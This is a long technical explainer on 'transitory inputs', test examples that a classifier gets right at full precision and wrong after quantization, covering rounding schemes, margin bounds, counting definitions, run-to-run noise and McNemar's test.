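# Transitory inputs: test examples a model gets right at full precision and wrong after quantization

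## How quantization can change a classifier's answer

Quantization stores the numbers inside a neural network with fewer bits, so that the network takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. A trained network usually uses 32 or 16 bits per number, and its quantized version uses 8, 4 or sometimes fewer. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed to multiply matrices by a factor of 16. Quantization also introduces rounding error, which sometimes changes the network's answer.

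A transitory input is a test example that the full-precision model classifies correctly and the quantized model gets wrong. The name comes from the term "transitory points" in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (Frank and Ardis, 2025), which adds a condition on a second network to the definition.

### Scores, answers and accuracy

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes a score, also called a logit, for each class. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. For example, scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and −1.0 for "horse" become about 58%, 39% and 3%. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, and the classifier's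 answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores, which is 0.4 in this example.

A test set is a collection of examples that were not used in training and whose correct labels are known. Accuracy is the share of these examples that the classifier gets right.

### How the rounding works

The usual method is uniform quantization, in which the permitted values lie at equal distances, like the marks on a ruler. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) set out a version for mobile processors that needs only integer arithmetic once the network is running. In the form that Nagel and colleagues give, a real number x becomes an integer q, and the integer then stands for an approximate real number x̂:

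q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

x̂ = s × (q − z)

Here b is the bit-width, s is the scale (the distance between neighbouring representable values) and z is the zero-point. The formula divides x by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero-point, and clamps the result, which means moving any value outside the range to the nearest end. The range holds 256 values at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Because the zero-point is an integer, a real zero is still exactly zero after being quantized and converted back. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) explains that this matters because networks routinely pad their inputs with zeros, and an inexact zero would introduce error at every padded edge. A simpler variant, symmetric quantization, sets z to 0 and typically allows q to be a negative or positive integer.

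The formula produces two kinds of error. Rounding moves a number within the range by at most half a step. Clipping moves a number outside the range to the nearest end, and this error has no upper limit. For example, 4 bits with a step of 0.1, starting from zero, cover the range from 0 to 1.5. Rounding changes 0.97 to 1.0, an error of 0.03, while clipping changes 2.3 to 1.5, an error of 0.8. Extending the range to 2.3 would avoid that clipping but widen every step by about half, to 0.15.

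The choice of range can greatly affect accuracy. Nagel and colleagues took ResNet18, an image classifier with 69.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, and rounded only its activations (the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer) to 4 bits. With ranges that covered every value, accuracy fell to 18.82%. With ranges that minimised the quantization error, and a separate criterion for the last layer's scores, it fell only to 59.07%. Both versions used 4 bits, so "a 4-bit model" is an incomplete description. A model's errors depend on the whole quantization scheme: the bit-widths, the scales, and the choice of which layers to round.

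### Static, dynamic and quantization-aware methods

Post-training quantization rounds the values in a trained network, with little or no further training. The weights, the numbers the network learned, don't change after training, so an engineer can choose their scales once. Activations change with every input, and engineers handle them in one of two ways.

Static quantization fixes the activation ranges in advance by running a small calibration set through the network. Nagel and colleagues find that 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images are usually enough. Dynamic quantization computes the range from each input's values as the network runs. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey, reports that the dynamic method is more accurate but needs more computation. According to *Quantamination* (2026), language-model servers that work at 8 bits now typically use a dynamic scale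 for each token (a word or piece of a word). A coarser dynamic method uses one scale for a whole block of activations. If the block holds several inputs, the rounding of each depends on the others, so the same photograph could in principle get different answers depending on which inputs share its block.

Frank and Ardis use "dynamic" for a more ambitious method, in which a small separate network, the bit-width policy, sets the number of bits for each layer's activations for each input.

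Quantization-aware training includes rounding in the training process so that the network learns weights that tolerate it. Training uses slopes to adjust the weights, but the slope of a rounding function is zero or undefined everywhere. The standard solution, the straight-through estimator, rounds on the forward pass and treats the slope as 1 on the backward pass. With this method, Nagel and colleagues got ResNet18 to 68.32% accuracy with both weights and activations at 4 bits, not far below full precision. Quantization-aware training requires a longer training run and labelled data. It also only simulates the rounding, so error counts on the simulated model may not match those on the chip. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) lists the gap between simulation and deployment among the field's persistent problems.

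Post-training methods can also work well, but a careless one can make a model useless. MobileNetV2, an image classifier for phones, has 71.72% accuracy at full precision. In the white paper's tests, plain 8-bit rounding reduced that to 0.12%, about the same as guessing among a thousand classes. Rescaling neighbouring layers so that their weights span similar ranges, and moving some large constants from one layer to the next, raised the 8-bit accuracy to 70.92%.

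### A flip worked by hand

A classifier with two classes, A and B, and two weights, 0.34 and −0.26, is small enough to check on paper. Its score is 0.34 times the first input number minus 0.26 times the second, and it answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. This single score stands for A's score minus B's, so its absolute value is the margin.

We now round the weights symmetrically with a step of 0.1. Dividing them by the step gives 3.4 and −2.6, which round to 3 and −3, so the quantized weights are 0.3 and −0.3. The inputs are not rounded.

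| Input | Full-precision score | Quantized score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.90) | 0.238 − 0.234 = +0.004 | 0.21 − 0.27 = −0.06 | A becomes B |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.306 − 0.052 = +0.254 | 0.27 − 0.06 = +0.21 | A stays A |
| (9, 10) | 3.06 − 2.60 = +0.46 | 2.7 − 3.0 = −0.30 | A becomes B |

The first input is transitory if its correct label is A, but if the correct label is B, rounding has corrected a mistake.

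The third input has the largest margin of the three, but it still flips. Rounding lowers both weights by 0.04, so it lowers each input's score by 0.04 times the sum of that input's two numbers, which is 0.064 for the first input, 0.044 for the second and 0.76 for the third. A margin is therefore large or small only relative to the rounding error on the same input.

For positive inputs, the full-precision model answers A when the second number is less than about 1.31 times the first (0.34 divided by 0.26). The quantized model answers A only when the second number is less than the first. Quantization therefore changes the answer from A to B when the second number is between 1 and about 1.31 times the first, and it never changes the answer from B to A for positive inputs.

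For linear classifiers like this one, *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) proves a bound on how often the rounded and unrounded answers differ. The part of it that concerns rounded weights is the average, over inputs, of

Δ² × (‖x‖² + 1) / (24 × score²)

where Δ is the step and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared input numbers. (A second term covers rounding of the inputs.) Halving the step divides the bound by four, and so does doubling the score. On the three inputs above it comes to about 60, 0.012 and 0.36. A bound of 60 on a probability is worthless, of course, but the order is sensible: the one input that keeps its answer has by far the lowest value. The bound treats rounding errors as random noise, so a low value makes a flip unlikely without ruling it out.

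### The margin condition

Let A be the top class at full precision, B the runner-up, and m the margin between their scores. Rounding adds an error d(A) to A's score and d(B) to B's, so the difference becomes m + d(A) − d(B). B overtakes A only if d(B) − d(A) exceeds m. Any other class starts further behind and needs a larger shift. Ignoring exact ties, the answer therefore changes only if rounding shifts the difference between A and some other class by more than m. Ruling out a change requires knowing the largest shift rounding can cause.

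Suppose now that no score moves by more than e. The worst that can happen is that A drops by e while B rises by e, which closes the gap by 2e. **A margin above 2e is safe.**

In the hand-worked example, the score is already a difference, so one can compare its shift directly with the margin. Each weight moves by at most half a step, 0.05, so the score moves by at most 0.05 times the sum of the input numbers. For (0.9, 0.2), that limit is 0.055, well under the margin of 0.254, so quantization can't change the answer whichever way the weights round.

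A margin below 2e does not guarantee that the answer will change, because rounding might raise all the scores together or raise the top class's score further. In the example, rounding pushes every positive input towards B, so those already classified as B keep that answer however small their margins are.

Lauter and Volkova (2020), in *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis*, apply the same reasoning to probabilities. If the top class has at least 60%, the runner-up has at most 40%, and each can move by 10 percentage points, half the gap, before they can meet. Working backwards through the softmax, they find that each score may be off by about 0.0165. This limit is very cautious, since probabilities of 60% and 40% correspond to a score margin of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405, and the condition on the scores therefore allows an error of 0.2 in each. Most of the difference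 comes from a loose constant in their softmax bound.

Quantization changes a classifier's answer on inputs with small margins, and some applications produce such inputs on purpose. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that show a rejected applicant the smallest change that would reverse the decision. That change moves the applicant only just across the decision boundary. On a standard set of census records, 12.1% of the changes that worked on the full-precision model failed on a quantized model whose bit-widths were chosen to balance size and accuracy. Training the quantized model to preserve the decisions at those points reduced the figure to 6.1%. Both percentages are for constructed points, and an ordinary test set will have far fewer examples so close to the boundary.

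### Why the condition is hard to use on a deep network

For one layer, e can be computed by multiplication. A deep network has dozens of layers, and each takes in the errors of the one before. *Spec2Weights* (2026) gives a bound on the error leaving each layer under ordinary 32-bit rounding. It is the bound on the error entering the layer, multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, plus the rounding error the layer adds. If the final output clears the decision threshold by more than the accumulated bound, rounding cannot change the decision.

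The worst-case bound grows quickly because it adds up the absolute values of the weights. Suppose that a unit adds up 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and each off by at most 0.01. If all the errors push the sum in the same direction, it can be off by 0.1, ten times as much as any one input. Another such layer can raise the error to 1. If the errors are independent and random in sign, they mostly cancel, and the typical error stays around 0.01 however many layers follow. A proof has to cover the worst case, which may be very different from what happens in practice.

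Geyer, Freitag and colleagues, working at Airbus, wanted guarantees for aircraft. In *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024), they computed worst-case bounds for ResNet18 with numbers rounded to fixed steps, but the bounds grew with the number of layers and they abandoned the approach as "not useful in practice". Lauter and Volkova got better results for MobileNet, a larger network, but they analyzed floating-point rounding, where small numbers get proportionally small errors. Their tool took about 4.2 hours per class on a laptop, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take close to six months.

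Outliers make e larger still, and they mean that no single value of e describes the model well, whether the scale is dynamic or static. For example, a layer's activations might lie between 0 and 2.55, which 8 bits cover in steps of 0.01. If one activation reaches 255 and the range is stretched to include it, the step becomes 1 and every value below 0.5 rounds to zero. With a dynamic scale, an input that produces such an outlier has its own activations rounded more coarsely. With a static scale, the outlier is clipped unless the calibration set contained one like it, in which case every input is rounded more coarsely.

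In transformers, the networks behind language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the layers' errors add up too. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) points out that a consistent bias, which a stretched scale can cause, therefore accumulates with depth. Its formula for random errors adds their variances, which assumes that the layers' errors are uncorrelated. That seems doubtful, because each layer's input already contains errors from earlier layers.

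*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal values of full-precision language models with those of versions whose weights had been rounded. Errors shrank in some places, stayed the same in others and grew elsewhere, and larger models amplified them less. Across 76 quantized configurations, 4 bits usually preserved performance, 2 bits often ruined it, and results at 3 bits varied. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B kept 39.3% of its above-chance performance with plain rounding and 88.5% with a more careful method. A formula based only on bit-width and the number of layers would give the same prediction for both versions.

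The condition becomes practical when only the last layer changes, because the error doesn't pass through any later layers. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses margins in this way to identify large groups of edits to a model's output layer that provably leave its predictions on a specified set of inputs unchanged. These edits include deleting weights or flipping their signs. The guarantees held in tests on the language models GPT-2 and OLMoE.

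## What counts as a transitory input and how to count them

Frank and Ardis define transitory points with two networks trained for the same task. One is the network under study, which they quantize. The other is a reference network, and only its full-precision answers matter. A test example is transitory if both networks classify it correctly at full precision and the quantized version of the network under study gets it wrong. As a set:

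T(strict) = { (x, y) : r(x) = y, f(x) = y, f_Q(x) ≠ y }

Here x is a test input, y is its correct label, r is the reference network, f is the network under study, and f_Q is that network after quantization with scheme Q. In their experiment, Frank and Ardis trained f to fail under its bit-width policy and r to withstand quantization, but the definition applies to any two networks.

The simpler definition from the previous section drops the reference network:

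T(simple) = { (x, y) : f(x) = y, f_Q(x) ≠ y }

This set contains every right-to-wrong change. The strict set lies inside it, so the strict count can never be the larger of the two.

Ten invented predictions show the difference:

| Example | Correct label | Reference network | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 6 | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 7 | dog | cat | dog | horse |
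| 8 | horse | horse | dog | horse |
| 9 | cat | cat | dog | horse |
| 10 | dog | cat | cat | cat |

The full-precision model gets seven examples right and the quantized model gets six. Examples 6 and 7 are transitory under the simple definition. Only example 6 is transitory under the strict one, because the reference network gets example 7 wrong.

Both definitions assume that the labels are correct. If example 6 is really a picture of a dog that someone mislabelled "cat", it still counts as transitory, even though quantization corrected the model's error.

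### What the reference network adds and what it costs

A network gets some examples right by luck, and would get them wrong if it were trained again from a different random start. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, as Yan and colleagues assume, each network got 5.2% of the images right that the other got wrong, or about one in fifteen of its correct answers.

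Requiring a second network to be right removes examples like these. This requirement probably removes a larger share of transitory inputs than of correct answers in general, because retraining and rounding both tend to change answers where the margin is small. Networks of this kind can usually handle the remaining examples, so errors on them are easier to attribute to quantization.

But one reference network is a weak filter, since two networks can get the same example right by luck. Frank and Ardis started both networks from the same trained weights, so the two probably share more lucky answers than separately trained networks would.

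A drawback of the strict definition is that the set depends on a second model, the reference network. If the reference network got example 7 right and example 6 wrong, the strict count would still be one, but for a different example. If it got every example wrong, the strict count would be zero, however much damage quantization had done. Two teams that use different reference networks therefore can't compare their strict counts directly, even if they quantize the same model in the same way.

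The filter can also remove errors that matter. Someone who replaces a working model with its quantized version loses the correct answer to example 7, even though another network would also have missed it. The simple definition is more useful for deployment decisions, while the strict definition suits research into the errors that rounding causes on inputs that aren't difficult in themselves.

### Membership depends on the network and the scheme

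Whether an input is transitory depends on the network and the quantization scheme. In the hand-worked classifier with weights 0.34 and −0.26, rounding with a step of 0.1 changed the answer for the input (0.70, 0.90) from A to B, which makes the input transitory. With a step of 0.02, both weights are whole numbers of steps (17 and −13), so rounding leaves the weights and the answer unchanged. A different classifier with weights 0.3 and −0.2 also answers A for this input, with a score of 0.03. A step of 0.1 represents its weights exactly, so the input is not transitory for that classifier at that step.

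The effect can be large in real networks. Frank and Ardis tested their brittle ResNet18 under several bit-width policies, which assign bits to layers, all with the same total number of bits. Its accuracy was 63.70% with the policy trained alongside it, 82.50% with random assignments and 87.08% with a policy trained for another network. So at least 23.38% of the test images were wrong under the first policy and right under the third. The effect depends on the network as well as the policy. The first policy lowered the accuracy of the original network, from which they had made the brittle one, by only 0.35 points.

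A list of "the transitory inputs in ImageNet" would be meaningless without a specified model and quantization scheme. One can still measure how often an input is transitory across many networks or schemes, but the resulting frequency is specific to that collection.

### Related counts

Researchers have counted similar sets of examples under several names, and some of the names mean different things in different papers.

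Yan and colleagues studied what happens when a company replaces an old model with a new one. They call an example a negative flip if the old model gets it right and the new one gets it wrong. Transitory inputs, under the simple definition, are exactly the negative flips that occur when a quantized model replaces the full-precision one.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, count changes in both directions, right to wrong and wrong to right, and call them flips. They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another for two reasons. When a model writes free text, two versions of it rarely produce exactly the same wrong answer, so nearly every question that both get wrong would count as a change. On multiple-choice questions, they argue that users may care less about such changes. A separate count, AllFlips, includes these wrong-to-wrong changes.

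Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses "flip rate" differently, to mean the share of positions in a text at which the model's most likely next token changes. This rate measures disagreement without reference to correct labels.

Two other measures count what stays the same after compression. Label loyalty (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, 2021) is the compressed model's accuracy when the original model's answers replace the correct labels, so a repeated mistake counts as correct. Correctness agreement (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, *The Illusion of Equivalency*, 2026) is the share of examples that both versions get right. Subtracting it from full-precision accuracy gives the simple transitory share. In the ten predictions, that is 70% minus 50%, or 20%.

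Compression-identified exemplars come from a different method. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, used 30 independently trained networks for each compression setting. They selected an image if the most common answer among the compressed networks differed from the most common answer among the uncompressed ones, whether or not the uncompressed networks' answer was right. They called these images "pruning identified exemplars", after pruning, the practice of deleting weights. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) use the broader name in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*.

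The later paper adds a second method based on how far the votes move. Suppose 20 of 30 uncompressed networks answer "cat" and 10 answer "dog", while the compressed networks split 16 to 14. "Cat" still wins, so the first method ignores the image. The second method adds up the changes in each class, 4 and 4, and gives the image a score of 8. The researcher then ranks the images by score and picks a cut-off, such as the top 10%, which alone determines how many images are selected.

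Using many networks accounts for chance much better than using a single reference network, but it can miss errors that matter to the owner of one network. If 30 networks each get a different image wrong only after quantization, the most common answer for every image could stay the same. The method may then select nothing, even though each network has a transitory input.

The ten invented predictions give these results:

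| Count | What it includes | Needs correct labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | Any change of answer | No | 4 (examples 6 to 9) |
| Flips | Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes | Yes | 3 (6, 7, 8) |
| Negative flips | Right-to-wrong changes | Yes | 2 (6, 7) |
| Transitory inputs, simple definition | Right-to-wrong changes | Yes | 2 (6, 7) |
| Transitory inputs, strict definition | Right-to-wrong changes that the reference network gets right | Yes | 1 (6) |
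| Label loyalty | Unchanged answers, right or wrong | No | 6 of 10 (1 to 5, 10) |
| Correctness agreement | Examples both versions get right | Yes | 5 of 10 (1 to 5) |
| Compression-identified exemplars | Examples whose most common answer differs between two groups of networks | No | Not defined for a single pair |

### Setting up the count

The full-precision and quantized models need identical inputs. Image classifiers usually subtract a fixed average from the pixel values and divide by a fixed spread before the first layer. If a phone app uses different constants from the test script, some answers will change for reasons unrelated to rounding. (Frank and Ardis altered these constants on purpose to simulate unfamiliar inputs.) For language models, the prompts must also have the same wording.

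For each example, the tester then records the correct label, both models' answers and both sets of scores in one file. That file is enough to compute every count in the table that compares a single pair of models. The strict count also requires the reference network's answers.

The scores matter partly because the top two can tie. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the top two scores are sometimes exactly equal. Felicio found exact ties in 0.15% to 6.21% of next-token choices, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. In a tie, the answer depends on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option. When a compression method changes the model only slightly, ties can account for most of the changed answers. Felicio therefore recomputed the final scores in 32 bits before analysing margins.

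### The converted model and its simulation

Researchers often simulate quantization by rounding the numbers, converting them back to floating point and running the network on standard hardware. A deployed model may instead multiply integers directly and rescale the result, using different kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the chip), so its answers can differ from the simulation's.

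*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) uses simulation to isolate the effect of lower precision from hardware problems such as numbers that overflow their storage. But a count meant for deployment should include those problems, because users will encounter them.

There is some evidence that the difference between simulated and real quantization is usually small. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) finds that simulation adds little error beyond that from quantization itself, though the added error is generally larger when the simulation runs in bfloat16 than in 32 bits. *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) compares the average prediction loss of real and simulated 4-bit language models, which agree within two standard errors in 29 of 30 comparisons. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. Simulation is therefore probably good enough for a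 first estimate, but a list of the affected inputs should come from the converted model.

### Separating rounding from run-to-run noise

Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The program that runs a model may change the order of its additions when it restarts or handles several requests together, and some answers will then change even if the weights stay the same.

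Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how much this matters. They tested two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), which choose one option from a fixed list. They used the same 2,400 questions in each comparison and counted any change in the chosen option, whether or not either answer was right. The ranges below cover both models.

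| What differed between the two runs | Changed answers out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| Restart of the llama.cpp engine, 16-bit model | 0 |
| Restart of the vLLM engine, 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit model | 0 to 22 |
| Different engine, 16-bit model | 6 to 16 |
| Eight requests at a time instead of one | 8 to 15 |
| Different kernel for one type of layer | 10 to 14 |
| 8-bit quantization, same engine | 21 to 51 |
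| 4-bit quantization, same engine | 84 to 139 |

All the 4-bit effects are clearly larger than the noise, but the smallest 8-bit effect, 21 changes, is about the same size as the largest effect of a restart. These two figures come from different engines, the programs that load a model and answer requests. The 21 changes occurred in llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit model changed nothing, so restarts probably didn't cause them. A tester needs to measure the noise in the engine that will run the quantized model, and to run the full-precision model in that engine too. Otherwise the effect of changing engines gets mixed in with the effect of rounding.

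Repeating a test without restarting the program can make results look more stable than they are. One running copy of an 8-bit model reproduced its own results exactly, but a fresh copy with identical settings differed by up to 0.94 in a score. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another language model, whose outputs were identical to the last bit when the engine reused the same kernels but differed when the order of additions changed. vLLM has a mode that fixes the order, but with 32 simultaneous requests it ran at 0.55 times the normal speed. The slowdown might be acceptable for a single test, but the result would leave out noise that users of the normal mode will see.

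Two runs may not be enough to measure the noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started a third copy of the 4-bit Clef in vLLM, the number of answers that differed between two copies ranged from 4 to 22, depending on the pair. But the number that differed from the original model varied by no more than two across the three copies, so the total was much steadier than the list of affected questions.

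To estimate the total, the tester can compare how often answers change after quantization with how often they change between repeated runs. The difference between these rates doesn't identify the affected inputs, because an example with a small margin may change because of quantization or ordinary variation between runs. A sensible rule for listing them is to start several fresh copies of each version and include an input only if every full-precision copy gets it right and every quantized copy gets it wrong. Inputs whose answers vary between copies of the same version belong on a separate list.

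### Choosing a denominator

The percentage of transitory inputs can be calculated with any of three denominators. Dividing by all test examples gives the chance that a random test example is transitory. Dividing by the examples that the full-precision model gets right gives the share of its correct answers that become wrong after quantization. Under the strict definition, the denominator can also be the examples that both networks get right at full precision.

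In the ten predictions, these denominators are 10, 7 and 6. Two inputs meet the simple definition, which is 20% of all examples and 29% of those the model gets right at full precision. One input meets the strict definition, which is 10%, 14% or 17%, depending on the denominator.

Yan and colleagues divide their negative flip rate by the rate they would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated, which makes results on easy and hard datasets easier to compare. For the ten predictions, the expected rate is 70% × 40% = 28%, so the relative rate is 20/28, or 71%. When a test combines several datasets, the percentage also depends on how they are weighted. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that weighting their twelve tasks equally, instead of by number of questions, multiplied the rate of changed answers by 1.26 to 1.36.

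Frank and Ardis report 23.60% transitory points for their ResNet18 pair but don't state the denominator. If they divided by the whole test set of about 3,600 images, there are about 850 transitory points. If they divided by only the images both networks get right, there are roughly 650 to 750, because the networks scored 88.17% and 88.09% and so were both right on somewhere between 76.26% and 88.09% of the images.

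## What an accuracy gap says about the number of transitory inputs

Many evaluations of quantized models report only the accuracy before and after quantization. Those two numbers set a minimum and a maximum for the number of transitory inputs, but the range is often wide.

### The accuracy gap is a difference between two counts

In a test set of N examples, let b be the number of right-to-wrong changes, c the number of wrong-to-right changes and d the number of examples that both versions get right. The full-precision model then gets d + b examples right and the quantized model gets d + c. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives:

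accuracy gap = (d + b)/N − (d + c)/N = (b − c)/N

The accuracy gap is therefore the share of examples that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. Under the simple definition, the number of transitory inputs is b, the right-to-wrong count. A gap of zero means only that b equals c, the wrong-to-right count, and both could be 0 or 1,000.

If an evaluation also reports the flip rate, (b + c)/N, the right-to-wrong share is half the sum of the flip rate and the gap. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured a flip rate of 9.03% and a gap of 0.79 points for a version of Llama-3.1 8B that computes attention in 8 bits. Half the sum is 4.91%, which matches their count of 1,241 right-to-wrong changes in 25,282 examples.

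Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the same identity as

quantized score = full-precision score + volume × (2f − 1)/N

where volume is b + c and f is the fraction of those changes that go from wrong to right. They point out that the identity is only approximate for benchmarks that average the scores of several categories. Suppose a benchmark has one category of 900 questions and another of 100, and gives each category half the weight. If quantization loses 9 answers in the large category and gains 5 in the small one, the changes are −1 and +5 points, and the published score rises by 2 points even though the model now gets four fewer questions right.

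### The smallest and largest possible counts

The right-to-wrong share can't be negative, and it can't be smaller than the gap, because wrong-to-right changes only reduce the gap. It also has two upper limits. Every right-to-wrong change was a correct answer at full precision, and every one is an error after quantization. So:

max(0, gap) ≤ right-to-wrong share ≤ min(full-precision accuracy, quantized error)

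Suppose a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right at full precision and 8,950 right after quantization. The gap is half a point, and the quantized model makes 1,050 errors. The number of right-to-wrong changes can be anything from 50 to 1,050:

| | Both right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | 8,950 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Most changes | 7,950 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 0 |

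The range is 1,000 images wide because the full-precision model made 1,000 errors. For a given accuracy gap, each error that quantization corrects must be offset by one more right-to-wrong change. The range is therefore much narrower for very accurate models. If accuracy falls from 99.5% to 99.4% on 10,000 images, between 10 and 60 images changed from right to wrong.

For one 4-bit build of Clef, the 27-billion-parameter decision model, Blagojevich and Sunderland found a net loss of 6 correct answers on 31,275 questions. The two accuracies alone allow anything from 6 to about 5,100 right-to-wrong changes. The actual number was 436, with 430 changes in the other direction. The upper limit is usually far too high, since reaching it here would require quantization to correct every mistake the full-precision model made.

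Counting disagreements can lower the upper limit, and it doesn't require correct labels. Disagreements include every flip in either direction, so the number of right-to-wrong changes is at most half the sum of the disagreements and the net loss. The Clef build changed 1,000 answers, which lowers the limit from about 5,100 to 503.

### Bounds for the strict definition

The strict definition removes any right-to-wrong change that the reference network gets wrong. It can't remove more examples than the reference network has errors, so:

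max(0, gap − reference error) ≤ strict share ≤ min(full-precision accuracy, quantized error, reference accuracy)

All these shares are fractions of the whole test set. If the reference network gets 9,200 of the 10,000 images right, it has 800 errors, and the strict count in the example can be anything from 0 to 1,050. A gap of half a point therefore doesn't prove that any strict transitory input exists.

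A large accuracy gap can prove that some inputs are transitory. If the quantized model gets only 7,000 images right, between 2,000 and 3,000 images change from right to wrong, and at least 1,200 of them are transitory under the strict definition. The worst case that Frank and Ardis constructed also has a gap large enough to put the lower limit above zero.

### Testing whether the gap is real

A small gap might be due to chance in which examples are in the test set. The usual check is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for before-and-after comparisons on the same subjects. It uses only the examples whose correctness changed.

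If quantization makes no difference to accuracy on average, each of these examples is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a fair coin. Score each right-to-wrong change as +1 and each wrong-to-right change as −1. The total is b − c. With fair coins its average is 0 and its variance is b + c, so the test compares the square of the total with that variance:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

With fair coins, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, and many researchers call a difference statistically significant when the statistic is above that value.

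With 150 changes from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, the statistic is 50² / 250 = 10. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time (the p-value). With 300 and 250 changes, the gap is the same, but the statistic is 50² / 550, or about 4.5, and the p-value is about 3%. Both results are significant at the 5% level, but the second is much weaker evidence of an accuracy loss, even though it has twice as many transitory inputs.

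Pairing the answers makes the test more sensitive. If the two accuracies in the example (90% and 89.5%) came from separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap would be 0.43 points, and half a point could easily be chance. The correct standard error, based on the 150 answers that became wrong and the 100 that became right, is 0.16 points. Most of the variation between test sets comes from how many easy and hard examples they contain, which affects both versions of the model equally. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty for compressed language models by a factor of about 2.2.

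The pairing requires identical inputs. *Compress and Forget* (2026), which tested language models' memory at 16, 8 and 4 bits, confirmed that the inputs were identical in all 23,075 trials.

When there are only a few changes, the exact version of the test is better because it calculates the coin-flip probabilities directly instead of relying on the approximate 3.84 threshold. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two examples in which one classifier scores 99.7% and another 99.6% on 10,000 cases. If 11 changes go one way and 1 goes the other, the exact p-value is about 0.006. If the split is 25 to 15, it is about 0.15, so the same gap could well be chance.

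### A model can pass the test with many transitory inputs

McNemar's test detects a net change in accuracy, so a model can pass it with any number of right-to-wrong changes if enough wrong-to-right changes offset them. In the example with a net loss of 50 images, the result stops being significant once the total number of changes exceeds about 650. At the upper limit, with 1,050 right-to-wrong changes and 1,000 wrong-to-right changes, the statistic is 1.2. For a given accuracy gap, a quantization scheme that causes more transitory inputs is therefore more likely to pass.

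Changes in the two directions often nearly balance, partly because wrong answers tend to have smaller margins and so change more easily. Several 2026 papers give counts that show this. Kübler and colleagues, at Amazon, proposed the exact test for detecting damage to compressed language models and applied it to six benchmarks. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *GHOST-Q*, used it on models that answer questions about images. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) used it on language models that call software tools in Polish, with an 8-bit model as the baseline for lower precisions. The table adds two of the Clef builds and gives the McNemar statistic for each pair of counts. A negative net loss means that accuracy rose.

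| Model and quantization | Examples | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | Statistic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit weights and activations | 25,282 | 1,095 | 1,106 | −11 | 0.05 | Kübler and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit attention | 25,282 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 199 | 17.3 | Kübler and colleagues |
| Clef 27B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M format) | 31,275 | 436 | 430 | 6 | 0.04 | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
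| Clef 27B, 4-bit (NVFP4 format) | 31,275 | 762 | 560 | 202 | 30.9 | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| Idefics3 8B, 4-bit, POPE benchmark | 9,000 | 257 | 145 | 112 | 31.2 | Rehman and Shafique |
| Idefics3 8B, 4-bit, AMBER existence questions | 4,924 | 67 | 127 | −60 | 18.6 | Rehman and Shafique |
| 7B tool-use model, 3-bit against 8-bit | 67 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 0.07 | *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* |

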